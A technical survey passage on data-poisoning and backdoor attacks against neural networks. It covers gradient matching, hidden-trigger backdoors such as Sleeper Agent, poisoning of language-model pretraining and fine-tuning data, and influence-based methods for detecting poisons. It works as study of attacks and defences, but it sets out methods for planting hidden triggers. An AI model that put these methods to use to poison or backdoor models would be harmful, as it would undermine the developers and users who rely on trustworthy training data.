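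Geiping and colleagues trained one ResNet-18 on clean data and another on poisoned data. In each epoch, they averaged the cosine between the adversarial gradient and the gradients of whole batches, including the clean images. Early in training, the average was positive for both networks. It then turned negative in the clean network, so ordinary training was pushing that network away from giving the target the attacker's label. In the poisoned network, it stayed positive throughout. This is good evidence that alignment created at one set of weights can last through a whole training run, though it comes from a single pair of networks, and an epoch's average can be positive even if many batches pushed the wrong way.

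One reason to expect some transfer to unseen models is that a copy of the target would match the target's gradient at any weights. Without a perturbation bound, such a copy would be the best poison. A looser bound lets the poisons come closer to it, so they should depend less on the particular surrogate.

### Which part of the randomness gets in the way?

Geiping and colleagues tested the attack on ten randomly drawn CIFAR-10 cases, each with its own target, false label and images to alter. They made one set of poisons per case and trained eight new victim models on it, 80 in all. The budget was 1% and the perturbation bound was 16, twice the bound in the dog-and-bird experiments.

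| Surrogates | Attacker models augmentation | Victim uses augmentation | Success rate | Standard error, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | no | no | 100% | 0 |
| 1 | no | yes | 32.50% | 12.27 |
| 8 | no | no | 78.75% | 11.77 |
| 1 | yes | yes | 91.25% | 6.14 |

The attack worked on all 80 victims in the top row, even though the attacker had never seen their starting weights or batches. New weights and a new data order were evidently not enough to stop it under these conditions. Augmentation did stop it, perhaps because cropping or flipping the picture disrupts a faint perturbation whose effect depends on its exact position.

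The attacker handles this by averaging over random crops and flips, as they did over starting weights. At each update, they crop and flip the poisons at random, as the victim will, and differentiate through that operation, so the perturbations have to work on average. This takes far less compute than averaging over starting weights, because a new crop requires almost no computation, while a new surrogate requires a whole training run.

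Geiping and colleagues conclude that modelling the augmentation can replace an ensemble of eight surrogates. The table supports this only weakly, because it lists the ensemble's victim models as trained without augmentation. If that entry is correct, the ensemble did worse than a single surrogate on the same easy task, and the paper doesn't explain why.

Witches' Brew also tests the objectives of older attacks while keeping the rest of its procedure the same. On ResNet-18, gradient matching succeeded in 90% of trials, Bullseye Polytope's objective in 3.75% and feature collision's in 1.25%. On a six-layer network, with a perturbation bound of 32, gradient matching succeeded in 86.25%, Bullseye Polytope's objective in 78.75% and feature collision's in 52.50%. Copying features therefore seems to fail mainly in deeper networks. MetaPoison, run with its own code, reached 42.50% on ResNet-18, but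 its settings had been chosen for a tighter bound combined with a colour shift, so tuning may explain some of the gap.

### Reading the error bar

The success rate of 32.50% is 26 successes in 80 trials. If the trials were independent, the standard error would be

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.325\times0.675}{80}}\approx 0.052$$

or about 5 percentage points. The paper gives 12.27. An appendix explains the difference. Geiping and colleagues first work out a success rate for each target from its eight victims, and then take the standard error of the ten rates. They do this because eight victims that share a target and a set of poisons are not eight independent tests of the attack.

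The reported standard error of 12.27 points lies between two extremes. If every target were equally easy to attack and only the seed decided the outcome, the ten success rates would differ only by chance and the standard error would again be about 5 points. If the seed made no difference, the attack on each target would always succeed or always fail, so there would really be only ten trials and the standard error would be about 15 points. The reported figure is much closer to the second case. In this experiment, differences between targets account for about 70% of the variance in outcomes and differences between seeds for about 30%. The 80 trained networks estimate the average success rate as precisely as 15 independent trials would.

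Each target has a whole number of successes from 0 to 8, and the ten numbers add up to 26. Computing the standard deviation with a divisor of ten reproduces most of the paper's other error bars, and with that divisor only four combinations give the reported error bar of 12.27. One of them is 8, 8, 4, 4, 2 and five zeros. In every one of these combinations, at least four of the ten targets were never misclassified as the attacker wanted.

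Only one combination of per-target results gives the 91.25% in the last row. The attack succeeded on eight targets in all eight runs, on one target in six runs and on another in three runs. Modelling the augmentation therefore improved the odds on targets that were already vulnerable and also made the attack work on targets where it had failed every time.

Training a thousand victims per target instead of eight would lower the standard error only from 12.3 to about 11.9 points. Testing 80 targets with one victim each would lower it to about 5 points with the same total number of victims as the original experiment, but it would require 80 sets of poisons instead of ten. The differences between targets may not come from the target images alone, because each case also had its own pair of classes, images to alter and run of the optimiser, any of which could have made the attack easy or hard.

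The later test by Xu and colleagues shows the same pattern on a larger scale. Poisoning always succeeded for most combinations of target and label, but mostly failed for a sizeable minority. To look for an explanation, they studied the adversarial gradient, which the poisons imitate. They moved a clean network's weights along this gradient and recorded the shortest single step that made the network give the target the attacker's label. In eight of the ten classes, the false label that was easiest to induce by poisoning needed a shorter step, on average, than the hardest one. The differences were small compared with the spread between images, so step length is only a rough guide to how easily poisoning will succeed.

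The choice of target matters more when the attack is weaker. Xu and colleagues found that, with 1% of the data poisoned, attacks on dog pictures succeeded 96% of the time for images that clean networks classify consistently and 99% of the time for images those networks often get wrong. With 0.1% poisoned, the rates were 26% and 66%, so testing only a strong attack can hide differences in how vulnerable targets are.

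### Other architectures and larger images

Geiping and colleagues ran the attack on the 100 fixed cases in the benchmark by Schwarzschild and colleagues, a harder test with a bound of 8.

| Surrogates | ResNet-18 | MobileNet-V2 | VGG11 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One ResNet-18 | 45% | 36% | 8% | 29.67% |
| Four ResNet-18 | 55% | 37% | 7% | 33.00% |
| Two of each architecture | 49% | 38% | 35% | 40.67% |

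The average for one surrogate is close to the 26% in the benchmark's results. More copies of ResNet-18 may have helped a little against ResNet-18, but they did not help against VGG11, where success rose from 8% to 35% once the attacker included that architecture. Averaging seems to help only with the kinds of variation that the surrogates contain. None of the three victims in the last row had an architecture that was new to the attacker, so the 40.67% does not measure how well the attack works against an unknown one.

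Gradient matching was also fast enough to use on ImageNet, which has about 1.28 million training images in 1,000 classes. Making the poisons took less than four hours on a graphics processor, compared with an estimated 500 days or more for MetaPoison. With a budget of 0.05% and a bound of 8, the attack succeeded on eight of ten newly trained ResNet-18 networks, a rate of 80% with a standard error of about 13 points. Geiping and colleagues trained only one victim for each of the ten targets, so the results can't separate the effect of the seed from that of the target.

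The budget of 0.05% of the dataset is larger than it sounds, because all the poisons come from the class whose label the attacker wants the target to receive. That budget is about 640 images, and an ImageNet class has roughly 1,300, so the attacker altered around half of the class. An outsider who can add a few pictures to a web dataset has far less control over any one class.

The attack had only slight success against Google's Cloud AutoML, a commercial service that MetaPoison had also attacked. The poisons had a very loose bound of 32 and aimed at a single target. In five training runs, the attacker's label was always among the model's top five predictions, but it ranked first only once.

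### Hiding the trigger

Gradient matching can also plant a backdoor whose trigger never appears in the training data. In *Sleeper Agent*, Souri, Fowl and colleagues (2021) altered images of one class so that a model trained on them would give that class's label to images of another class that carried a small coloured patch. Searching the training images for a repeated pattern would therefore not reveal the patch.

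The adversarial loss is now an average over many images,

$$L_{\text{adv}}(\theta)=\mathbb{E}_{x\sim S}\big[L(x+p,\,y_a;\theta)\big]$$

where $S$ is the source class, $x+p$ is a picture with the patch on it and $y_a$ is the attacker's label. The attacker estimates its gradient from training pictures of the source class, and then aligns the poisons' gradient with it as before. This is a harder task than misleading a network about one photograph, because the backdoor has to work on pictures that the attacker has never seen. Souri and colleagues therefore added two techniques.

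One technique is to alter the images with the largest gradients on the surrogate model. This is plausible for the same reason that forgettable poisons worked well in visible-trigger attacks. An image that the network already fits has almost no gradient for the attacker to redirect.

The other technique addresses a weakness that MetaPoison shares, which is that the surrogates train only on clean data. In Sleeper Agent, the attacker pauses the optimisation several times to retrain the surrogate on data that includes the current poisons, then continues from the new weights.

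Souri and colleagues measured how often the trigger worked on test images of the source class, averaged over random pairs of classes. They used CIFAR-10 with 1% of the images poisoned and a bound of 16.

| Version of the attack | Trigger success | Standard error, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Patch always in the same corner | 19.25% | 3.01 |
| Patch in random positions | 33.95% | 4.57 |
| Random positions and retraining | 59.42% | 5.78 |
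| Random positions and choice of images | 63.49% | 6.13 |
| All three | 85.27% | 5.90 |

Retraining added about 25 points by itself, and the choice of images added about 30. Together they added 51, nearly the sum of the separate gains, which suggests that they solve different problems. On ImageNet, with 0.05% of the images poisoned, retraining doubled the trigger's success rate from 22% to 44%.

It is less clear why retraining works. Each round shows the attacker how a network responds to the poisons, but it also produces new weights at which to measure the alignment, so the attack averages over more networks. Comparing retraining with an ensemble partly separates the two effects. Four surrogates trained only on clean data raised trigger success from 63% to 75%, while one surrogate retrained four times raised it to 85%. New weights probably explain part of the gain, and information about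 how networks respond to the poisons explains the rest. Four surrogates with four retrainings reached 88%, which is within the margin of error of the 85% result.

Souri and colleagues also tracked the cosine similarity between the poisons' gradient and the adversarial gradient while victims were training. It was far higher for the full attack than for the version with only random patch positions. The full attack was also more successful, which supports the explanation behind Proposition 1.

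As with single targets, success varied widely between trials. The full attack's trigger success averaged 85% but was above 95% in most trials, so a minority must have gone badly. Souri and colleagues attribute much of the variation to the pair of classes, since in some classes the object fills the picture and outweighs the patch. The attack also weakens quickly under tighter limits. Trigger success was 50% with 100 poisons and 25% with 50, and fell to 37% when the bound was 8 instead of 16.

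Trigger success also fell when the attacker didn't know the victim's architecture. Poisons made on one ResNet-18 had about 30% trigger success on two other architectures. Poisons made on an ensemble of models averaged 54% over three victims when the ensemble left out the victim's architecture, compared with 73% when it was included.

### Tests from 2025 and 2026

Gradient matching still works well enough on small image networks that researchers use it to test new defences. In *SAGE*, Han, Atefi and colleagues (2026) attacked 20 targets on CIFAR-10 with 500 poisons per target and trained ResNet-18 victims from scratch. Without a defence, the attack succeeded on 75% of the targets at a bound of 8, 95% at 16 and 100% at 22. Their defence, which starts from two confirmed poisons, reduced these rates to between 0% and 5%.

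The rise with the bound could mean that less restricted poisons depend less on the surrogate, or only that larger perturbations are stronger. The 75% is well above the 45% that Geiping and colleagues reported for the same architecture and bound. The difference has a standard error of about 11 points, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. Han and colleagues used different targets and trained their victims for 200 epochs, and either choice might explain the gap.

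Sleeper Agent did much worse in a recent comparison. Yang, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested it in *Checkerboard* on CIFAR-10 with 20 poisons and a bound of 10, and the trigger succeeded 0.7% of the time. It succeeded 36% of the time on a collection of celebrity faces with the same number of poisons. The CIFAR-10 result is unsurprising, since Souri and colleagues had already seen a steep decline at 50 poisons with a looser bound.

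A test on 100 classes of ImageNet is stronger evidence against Sleeper Agent. Yang and colleagues used 520 poisons and a bound of 16, close to the conditions under which Souri and colleagues reported 44%, and the trigger's success rate was zero. However, they tested only one pair of classes, and the attack's success varies greatly between pairs. They also report results for test-time triggers as strong as the training perturbation and 1.5 times as strong. Sleeper Agent's scores differ slightly between the two, which suggests that they limited the strength of its patch as well. If so, the patch was far fainter than the solid one that Souri and colleagues used. Yang and colleagues were also promoting a rival attack, which adds a faint checkerboard to the training images and reached 96% on CIFAR-10 with the same number of poisons (20). A defender could find that pattern in the training data,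 whereas Sleeper Agent's patch does not appear there.

In *Winter Soldier*, Bouaziz, Usunier and colleagues (2025) extended the method from images to text. They used it to mark a dataset so that its owner could later tell whether someone had trained a language model on it. They chose a random "secret" prompt and response, then created texts whose gradient points in the same direction as the gradient of learning that response. Neither the prompt nor the response appears in the training data. Tokens (words or pieces of words) can't be adjusted by small amounts as pixels can, so they optimised a probability for every possible token at each position and then sampled tokens from the result.

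They made these texts using one trained model and tested them by pretraining another from different starting weights. Poisoning less than 0.005% of the training tokens left a detectable mark in models with up to 1.4 billion weights. In their main comparison of methods, on a model with 360 million weights, the probability of a signal this strong arising by chance was as low as $10^{-14}$. This shows that gradient matching can work across seeds in language-model pretraining as well. But leaving a detectable mark is a much weaker goal than controlling what the model writes. The test counts a token of the secret response as a hit if it is among the model's 20 most likely continuations, out of a vocabulary of about 49,000, so a model can carry an unmistakable mark and still hardly ever produce the secret response.

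## Can an attacker compute influence directly and optimise the data with it?

Gradient matching aligns two gradients and relies on ordinary training to change the victim, without estimating how much the poisons will change it. An attacker could instead take a formula that predicts the change in loss on the target and adjust the pixels of a training image to make the prediction as favourable as possible. Some of these formulas describe only the final weights, while others follow every training step.

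### Following the influence function into the pixels

Koh and Liang tried this in 2017 with the influence function. To study an altered image, they take a little weight away from the original example $z=(x,y)$ and give it to $(x+\delta,y)$, which has the same label. If the change $\delta$ is small, the loss on a test input $z'$ changes by about

$$-\frac{1}{N}\,\nabla_\theta L(z';\hat\theta)^\top H^{-1}\big[\nabla_x\nabla_\theta L(z;\hat\theta)\big]\,\delta$$

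The matrix in square brackets gives the effect of each pixel on the gradient of the image's loss with respect to each weight. Apart from the minus sign, everything in front of $\delta$ is the gradient of the influence score $\mathcal{I}_{\text{IF}}(z,z')$ with respect to the pixels of $z$. If $z'$ carries the attacker's label, moving the pixels along this gradient should lower the adversarial loss.

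The test used the dog-and-fish task that Shafahi and colleagues later reused, with 1,800 training images. For each test image, Koh and Liang moved the pixels of one training image a small step in the direction given by the sign of the gradient, retrained the model, and repeated this 100 times. They raised the loss on the correct label, which has the same effect when there are only two classes. Altering one training image flipped the prediction on 335 (57%) of the 591 test images that the model had classified correctly. Altering two flipped 77%, and altering ten flipped all but one. Altering one training image also flipped the predictions on 16 of 30 photographs of the same dog at once.

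Each altered image rounds to the same 8-bit image as the original, so saving it as an ordinary image file would erase the attack. The victim would have to accept images at a higher precision. In the network's last feature layer, however, the change was about as large as the typical distance between a training image and the average of its class. The attack had moved the image in a direction in which the training images hardly vary, so they do little to counter it. More training data would probably add variation in such directions, and Koh and Liang expect the attack to get harder as the training set grows.

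Ambiguous images make good poisons. The image that flipped the model's predictions on the 16 dog photographs showed both a dog and a fish. The model was 77% confident in that image's label, compared with 90% for the next least certain image. Such images have large gradients, and Souri and colleagues later used gradient size to choose images for Sleeper Agent.

The setting was very favourable to the attacker, though. The victim trained only the last layer of a pretrained network, and the attacker had the other layers, so training amounted to logistic regression on known features. The seed could therefore hardly affect the outcome, and the assumptions behind the influence function nearly held. The experiment shows that the gradient of influence is useful when the influence estimate is accurate, but it provides no evidence about victims that train all their layers from random weights.

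### Infusion

Rosser, Kirk and colleagues (2026), in *Infusion*, extended the attack to networks in which every layer is trained. They compute the influence with EK-FAC and damping instead of an exact inverse Hessian. They trained a small residual network on 45,000 CIFAR-10 images for ten epochs and then attacked it in three steps:

1. Score every training image by its influence on the target and choose the 100 whose removal should help the attacker most.
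2. Adjust the pixels of those 100 images in 50 small steps along the gradient of predicted influence.
3. Go back to the weights saved after epoch 9 and repeat the last epoch with the altered images in place of the originals.

The attack covered 200 test images, each paired with all ten classes as the attacker's label. The probability of the attacker's label rose for all 2,000 pairs, by 23 percentage points on average, with a standard deviation of 28 points. Because the standard deviation is larger than the average and no value was negative, the rise must have been small for many pairs and large for some.

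The attacker's label was the network's top prediction in 10% of cases before the attack and in 37% afterwards. The 10% comes from the design, because the network already predicted one of the ten labels tried for each image. Of the other 1,800 image-label pairs, the attack changed the top prediction to the attacker's label in 547, or about 30%. This figure is more useful than the 100% success rate that Rosser and colleagues report, which counts any increase in the label's probability as a success.

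Random noise of the same size had almost no effect, which shows that the direction of the changes matters. Replacing the most influential training image with a mislabelled copy of the target was less effective than Infusion, but replacing all 100 images with such copies was more effective. The choice of images also mattered, since altering 100 random images gave a much weaker attack.

But these victims shared nine of their ten epochs with the run on which the attacker had computed the influence, so their weights were already close to the point where the estimate applies. When Rosser and colleagues retrained from earlier checkpoints, and finally from the start, the effect generally shrank as the retraining got longer. They suggest that longer retraining gives the model more chance to recover from the poisons and lets the errors of a first-order estimate build up. A 30% flip rate after one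 epoch of retraining therefore can't be compared with the success rates of gradient matching, whose victims started from random weights.

Infusion also transferred between architectures, but only weakly. Rosser and colleagues made poisons on the residual network and on a simple convolutional network, and tested each set on both. Poisons from the simple network worked better on the residual network than the reverse. Across architectures, the probability of the attacker's label often rose by 0.2 to 0.5, compared with at most 0.1 for random noise. Those figures come from a chart of the best result for each pair of classes, with three test images per pair, so the typical effect was smaller.

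The results on text were weaker still. One experiment used a small transformer, the type of network behind current language models, that had learned to encrypt short texts by shifting each letter a fixed number of places. The attack raised the probability of a wrong shift, but in the one example that Rosser and colleagues examine closely, the model still gave the right one a high probability. Success also depended on the structure of the task. With a 26-letter alphabet, shifts that share a factor with 26 were easier to attack. With a 29-letter alphabet, where no shift shares a factor with 29, success was uniformly lower. Rosser and colleagues conclude that the attack mainly amplifies patterns that the model has already learned. The test was also easier than a real attack through web pages, because the attacker could add any small vector to the model's internal representation of each letter,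 which cannot be done by publishing text.

A more realistic test used a language model with eight million weights, trained on 2.12 million children's stories. The aim was to make it predict one animal where it would normally predict another, such as "cat" instead of "bee". The attack replaced about 19 tokens in each of 100 stories, and the last 1,000 training steps, which covered 64,000 stories, were then repeated. The probability of the chosen animal rose more than that of other animals, so the effect was specific to that animal. However, the chosen animal became more likely than the original one at only 0.1% of the positions tested. The edits were also odd. In one story, the optimisation removed the word "cat" and inserted "bee" and "hive", so a filter that looks for examples of the planted behaviour would have found nothing there.

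Rosser and colleagues say there is no good evidence that their attacks would survive a full pretraining run or the further training that usually follows it. *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026) instead uses influence to select responses in a language model's fine-tuning data, then rewrites them in full. Coherent rewriting lets the attacker change what the model learns from an example, whereas Infusion has to find useful changes among small, single-token substitutions.

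### Differentiating through every training step

Infusion computes influence from the end point of training. *Optimizing ML Training with Metagradient Descent* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2025) instead differentiates through the entire run. The result, which the paper calls a metagradient, is the gradient of some final outcome with respect to any continuous choice made before training, such as the learning rate or the weight on each training example. For an attacker, the choice is the pixels of the poisoned images.

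For plain stochastic gradient descent and a single target, the metagradient is

$$\nabla_P L(z';\theta_T)=-\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\alpha_t\,\nabla L(z';\theta_T)^\top\left[\prod_{k=t+1}^{T-1}\big(I-\alpha_kH_k\big)\right]\nabla_P\nabla_\theta L(B_t;\theta_t)$$

The factor on the right measures how the poisons' pixels change batch $t$'s contribution to the weight update. The other factors work as in unrolled differentiation, and the sum covers every step at which a poison appears. For a given seed, the formula gives the exact derivative of the outcome.

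A computer evaluates the formula from the last training step to the first, so it needs the weights at every step in reverse order, and storing them all takes too much space. Engstrom and colleagues use a method called REPLAY, which saves the weights at a few points and reruns the stretches in between as needed. For a run of $T$ steps, if REPLAY divides each stretch into $k$ parts, it stores roughly $k\log_kT$ sets of weights and takes about as much computation as $1+\log_kT$ training runs, plus the differentiation. For a run of 1,024 steps, $k=2$ would mean about 20 stored sets and eleven runs, and $k=32$ about 64 sets and three runs. Rerunning a stretch is useful only if it gives the same weights, so the researchers fix the data order, the augmentation and every other source of randomness.

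### Why training has to be smooth first

The exact gradient of an ordinary training run was nearly useless. Engstrom and colleagues often got infinite values when they computed it. The long product in the formula may explain this. If its factors enlarge a small change by just 5% per step in some direction, 1,000 steps multiply that change by about $10^{21}$. This is probably the same sensitivity that Summers and Dinneen saw when they changed one weight by the smallest possible amount. When training is this sensitive, a derivative that is correct at one exact setting of the pixels may be wrong after a tiny change to them.

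Engstrom and colleagues therefore look for training routines whose result changes smoothly with the data. They test a routine by running it three times with the same seed. The first run uses the original images, the second adds a small random pattern to 1,000 of them, and the third adds twice that pattern. If a weight moves in the same direction from the first run to the second as from the second to the third, the gradient at the first point would have predicted the later movement. The test's score averages this agreement over all the weights, with more emphasis on those that move most, and runs from −1 to 1.

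Standard training routines scored badly for smoothness. Wider networks, suitable batch sizes, batch normalisation before the nonlinear units, and a smaller output from the last layer all raised the score. The smoothest routines were still close to the best in accuracy. They were also easier to attack in practice, because following the metagradient raised the loss on held-out images further.

### The poisoning test

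The attack was designed to lower overall accuracy. Engstrom and colleagues split CIFAR-10 into 40,000 training, 10,000 validation and 10,000 test images, and gave the attacker control of 1,000 training images (2.5%). At each update, they trained a network on the current data, computed the metagradient of its loss on a batch of validation images, and moved each pixel a fixed step in the direction that raised this loss. Networks reached 92.4% test accuracy when trained on clean data and 78% when trained on the poisoned data, which is below the 83% that a single-layer network reaches when trained on clean images.

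Under the same constraints, an earlier attack called Gradient Cancelling lowered accuracy by less than one point. As Engstrom and colleagues describe it, the attacker first finds a set of weights that performs badly, then makes poisons whose gradient cancels the clean data's gradient there, so that those weights become a minimum of the training loss. Suya and colleagues' attack also starts from a chosen set of bad weights. In a deep network, such a minimum may exist without any training run from random weights reaching it. This could explain the small drop, although Engstrom and colleagues did not test this explanation. They note that Gradient Cancelling was originally reported to cause a larger drop with poisons that were not restricted to valid pixel values.

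The 14-point fall is much larger than what MetaPoison achieved against test images in general, but the comparison is unfair because the constraints here were far looser. The attacker could give every pixel any valid value and change the labels, including splitting a label between several classes, so the poisons were not clean-label and did not have to resemble the originals. The comparison with Gradient Cancelling is fair in this respect.

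A real attacker can't make the victim adopt a smooth training routine, so Engstrom and colleagues put the finished poisons into the training set of a corresponding standard routine. Accuracy fell from 92.8% to 82.6%. About 70% of the damage carried over, even though the attacker had never differentiated through the standard routine. An attacker can therefore optimise the poisons on a convenient surrogate and still harm an ordinary network. However, the two routines were closely related, so the test provides little evidence about a very different architecture.

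### An attacker who can watch the run

An attacker who can see the victim's weights during training does not need to predict the run or average over possible runs. *Inverting Gradient Attacks Makes Powerful Data Poisoning* (Bouaziz, El-Mhamdi and Usunier, 2024) studies this case, which could arise when many participants help train a shared model. The attacker sees the current weights at every step but not the clean part of the batch, so it uses a separate sample of similar data instead.

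At each step, the attacker computes a harmful gradient and then searches for images and labels that would produce it. This reverses a technique from privacy research, where an eavesdropper reconstructs someone's private images from the gradients those images produced. The eavesdropper knows that a matching image exists, but there may be no image that produces the attacker's harmful gradient. A CIFAR-10 image has only 3,072 adjustable values, far fewer than the weights in a typical network, and its pixels must stay within the valid range.

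The most successful harmful gradient came from earlier work on attackers who send gradients directly. It starts from the average honest gradient and shifts each weight's entry by a multiple of its usual variation, so that it blends in with the others. When Bouaziz and colleagues sent it directly as 1% of each batch, a convolutional network's accuracy never rose above chance. When they instead used images made to imitate that gradient, also at 1%, three of four networks collapsed. The fourth did not, even though the attacker had seen its weights throughout training. The limits on which gradients an image can produce are therefore an obstacle separate from the seed.

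The choice of optimiser mattered even more. The collapses happened under plain stochastic gradient descent, while Adam, a common alternative that rescales the gradient at each step, kept the weights from diverging. With 1% poisons, the best validation accuracy under Adam was 66.3%, compared with 67.1% on clean data. With 20% poisons, it was 62.1%, and the network took 22 epochs to get there instead of four.

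The 1% budget also understates how many images the attacker contributes, because the attacker makes new poisons for every batch. Over the 50 epochs, the attacker would submit about half as many different images as the clean training set contains. Someone who posts a fixed set of pictures online cannot add new poisons to each batch or see the model's weights.

### Does an exact gradient fit the poisons to one run?

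The attacks differ in how much of training they differentiate through and how many runs they draw on. The table includes MetaPoison for comparison.

| Method | What the attacker differentiates | Work for one update | Runs used to make the poisons | Victims |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Koh and Liang's attack | estimated shift of the final weights | an inverse-Hessian calculation, then retraining of the last layer | one, on a problem with a single minimum | same frozen features |
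| Infusion | the same estimate, with approximate curvature | little, once the curvature is known | one | mostly one more epoch from the attacker's own checkpoint |
| MetaPoison | two training steps | two steps on each of 24 surrogates | 24 at a time, with restarts | new runs |
| Metagradients | every training step | several training runs | a new one for each update | new runs |
| Gradient inversion | the poisons' gradient at the current weights | part of a fresh search at every training step | the victim's own | the run under attack |

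Huang and colleagues defended MetaPoison's short look-ahead partly by arguing that an exact gradient for one run would fit the poisons to that run. The metagradient experiment is the best available test of this argument, because its gradients are exact. At every update, Engstrom and colleagues trained a network from new random weights on newly shuffled data and measured its test accuracy before changing the poisons again. Each accuracy they report therefore comes from a network that had played no part in making the poisons it was trained on, which shows that the poisons work on new seeds.

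The procedure also averages over runs, though it never trains an ensemble. Provided the loss is smooth enough,

$$\nabla_P\,\mathbb{E}_\xi\big[L(z';\theta(D_c\cup P,\xi))\big]=\mathbb{E}_\xi\big[\nabla_P L(z';\theta(D_c\cup P,\xi))\big]$$

so the exact gradient for one randomly chosen run is a noisy but unbiased estimate of the gradient for all runs. Over many updates the noise partly cancels, as it does between batches in ordinary training. Smooth training matters here for a second reason, because an average that includes infinite gradients is meaningless. Engstrom and colleagues also use only the sign of each gradient entry, which prevents one extreme run from moving a pixel further than any other run does. The sign introduces some bias of its own, but it makes the procedure more robust.

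The warning from Huang and colleagues applies to an attacker who keeps differentiating through the same run, because exact gradients are evidently not a problem in themselves. Two of the older results fit this reading. MetaPoison failed on new networks when it used a single surrogate, and Infusion, which computes everything from one run, became less effective as the victim retrained for longer. Infusion is weaker evidence because its gradients are approximate, so its poisons might fade either because they fit one run too closely or because the influence estimate was poor from the start.

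None of these papers ran the exact-gradient attack both with a single repeated seed and with a new seed for each update, which is the comparison that would separate the two explanations. The metagradient test also aimed to lower average accuracy, which depends unusually little on the seed. Average accuracy barely differed between Jordan's networks, so even one poisoned network can show that a 14-point fall is not luck. Engstrom and colleagues call general damage strictly harder than misclassifying a chosen image, and it is harder in that a few poisons must affect many predictions. But the attacker does not have to overcome the large differences between runs that a targeted attack faces. None of these papers tested whether metagradients would beat gradient matching on a single bird, at a bound of 8 and with correct labels.

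## Can influence scores find the poisoned examples?

A targeted attack or a backdoor works because a few training examples have a large effect on certain predictions, and a defender can look for that effect. Suppose 50 poisons in a training set of 50,000 images change a prediction that the other 49,950 images support. Those 50 must have unusual influence, individually or as a group. If the defender ranks the training set by influence on that prediction, the poisons should appear near the top.

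If the poisons are near-copies, an exact leave-one-out ranking scores each one too low, because removing one leaves the others to produce the same effect. Gradient scores are less affected by this because they measure how each example's gradient would change the weights, not what would happen if the example were removed.

To compute such a ranking, the defender needs the training data, the trained model or checkpoints from its training, and a prediction to investigate, perhaps one a user reported because the model misread a stop sign. Someone who has only downloaded a finished model can't do it. The defender doesn't have to guess which label the attacker wanted, because the compromised model outputs it.

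### Averaging over twenty networks

Karthikeyan and Søgaard used this reasoning to test the influence scores themselves. They had found leave-one-out influence too unstable to serve as a standard, so they planted poisoned examples that they knew should score highest. On MNIST, they added a trigger to 100 training images of the digit 0, about a tenth of the training set, and labelled them 1. They trained 20 networks on this data with different starting weights and data orders. Then they put the trigger on 100 test images of 0 and averaged each training image's scores over the 20 networks. On CoMNIST, they did the same with the letters A and B.

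On MNIST, the poisons had a higher mean score than the clean images of either class, whichever measure they used. On CoMNIST, this was true only of the gradient cosine and the two versions of TracIn. (The paper's introduction counts the gradient cosine among the failures on CoMNIST, but the chart's caption and the discussion of the results count it among the successes.)

Averaging scores over several networks makes the defender less dependent on any one network. Karthikeyan and Søgaard's chart also includes the lowest and highest results from any single network, to show how much individual scores vary. But averaging removes only the errors that differ from run to run. Representer point selection, which compares the last-layer features of two images and multiplies the result by how badly the network fits the training image, was one of the measures that failed on CoMNIST. Its averages over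 two separate sets of 20 networks had a correlation of 0.943, so more networks would hardly have changed the scores. The plain product of the two gradients also failed, and the correlation between its two averages was 0.865.

These measures therefore made much the same error in most networks. The lengths of the gradients were probably the cause, because the gradient cosine, which is the gradient product divided by those lengths, succeeded where the product failed.

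The test was also easy, with a visible trigger and many poisons. It compared only the mean scores of groups, whereas a defender has to decide about each image separately. A few very high scores can raise the mean of 100 poisons.

### Why a well-learned poison gets a low score

In *Identifying a Training-Set Attack's Target Using Renormalized Influence Estimation*, Hammoudeh and Lowd (2022) explain why gradient lengths mislead. They built a test that any useful score should pass. They added 150 handwritten zeros from MNIST, all labelled "airplane", to 10,000 clean CIFAR-10 photographs of frogs and airplanes. Networks trained without the zeros labelled new zeros "airplane" about half the time, while networks trained with them always did. The 150 zeros were clearly responsible, and they look nothing like the other images.

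Hammoudeh and Lowd trained 30 networks with different starting weights and ranked the training images by their influence on a new image of a zero. A ranking can be scored by the area under its precision-recall curve. At each point in the ranking, recall is the share of all poisons found so far, and precision is the share of images so far that are poisons. The area is 1 if every poison ranks above every clean image. A random ranking would score about 0.015 here.

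| Measure | Original | With gradients rescaled to length 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Influence functions | 0.029 | 0.215 |
| Representer points | 0.030 | 0.778 |
| TracIn | 0.140 | 0.617 |
| TracIn, checkpoints | 0.309 | 0.977 |

The original scores did badly because the networks learned the zeros so well. For a network with two classes, let $f$ again be its score before the score becomes a probability, and $p$ the probability that it gives to the example's own label. The length of the example's gradient is then

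$$\lVert\nabla L(z;\theta)\rVert=(1-p)\,\lVert\nabla f(x;\theta)\rVert$$

If the network gives an image of a zero its label with a probability of 0.9999, the first factor is 0.0001. For an ambiguous photograph of a frog with a probability of 0.6, the factor is 0.4, which is 4,000 times as large. Suppose $\nabla f$ has the same length for both images. Even if the zero's gradient points in exactly the same direction as the test image's, and the frog's has a cosine of only 0.01 with it, the frog scores 40 times higher.

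Hammoudeh and Lowd call this the low-loss penalty. They prove that, for a single output and common losses such as the logistic loss, the example with the lower loss always has the smaller gradient with respect to that output. During training, the median loss on the zeros was usually several orders of magnitude lower than on the photographs. This is another form of the masking problem. The network has already learned the rule from the other zeros, so each zero has a low loss and looks unimportant.

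Measures that use only the final weights are affected most, because by then the network has learned the poisons. TracIn also uses earlier points in training, when the network was still learning them. Its checkpoint version did better than the version that follows individual batches, and Hammoudeh and Lowd attribute this to chance in the data order. In the third epoch alone, the median loss on the zeros varied by seven orders of magnitude, so a zero that came early in that epoch was scored as far more influential than one that came late. The checkpoint version avoids this by scoring every image at the same points in training.

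The remedy is to replace every gradient with a vector of length 1 that points the same way. Applied to checkpoint TracIn, and leaving out a constant for the batch size, this gives

$$\mathcal{I}_{\text{GAS}}(z,z')=\sum_{i=1}^{k}\alpha_i\,\frac{\nabla L(z';\theta_{t_i})\cdot\nabla L(z;\theta_{t_i})}{\lVert\nabla L(z';\theta_{t_i})\rVert\,\lVert\nabla L(z;\theta_{t_i})\rVert}$$

Gradient aggregated similarity (GAS) is the cosine similarity between the training and test gradients, summed over training with more weight where the learning rate was higher. Rescaling the test gradient also matters, because otherwise a few checkpoints with a high test loss, usually early ones, could dominate the sum.

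A refinement rescales the gradient separately for each layer of the network, so that all layers count equally. Without this, the scores could miss a poison whose effect lay in the middle layers. In one test, the first and last layers held 0.04% of the weights but accounted for more than half of the length of the target's gradient.

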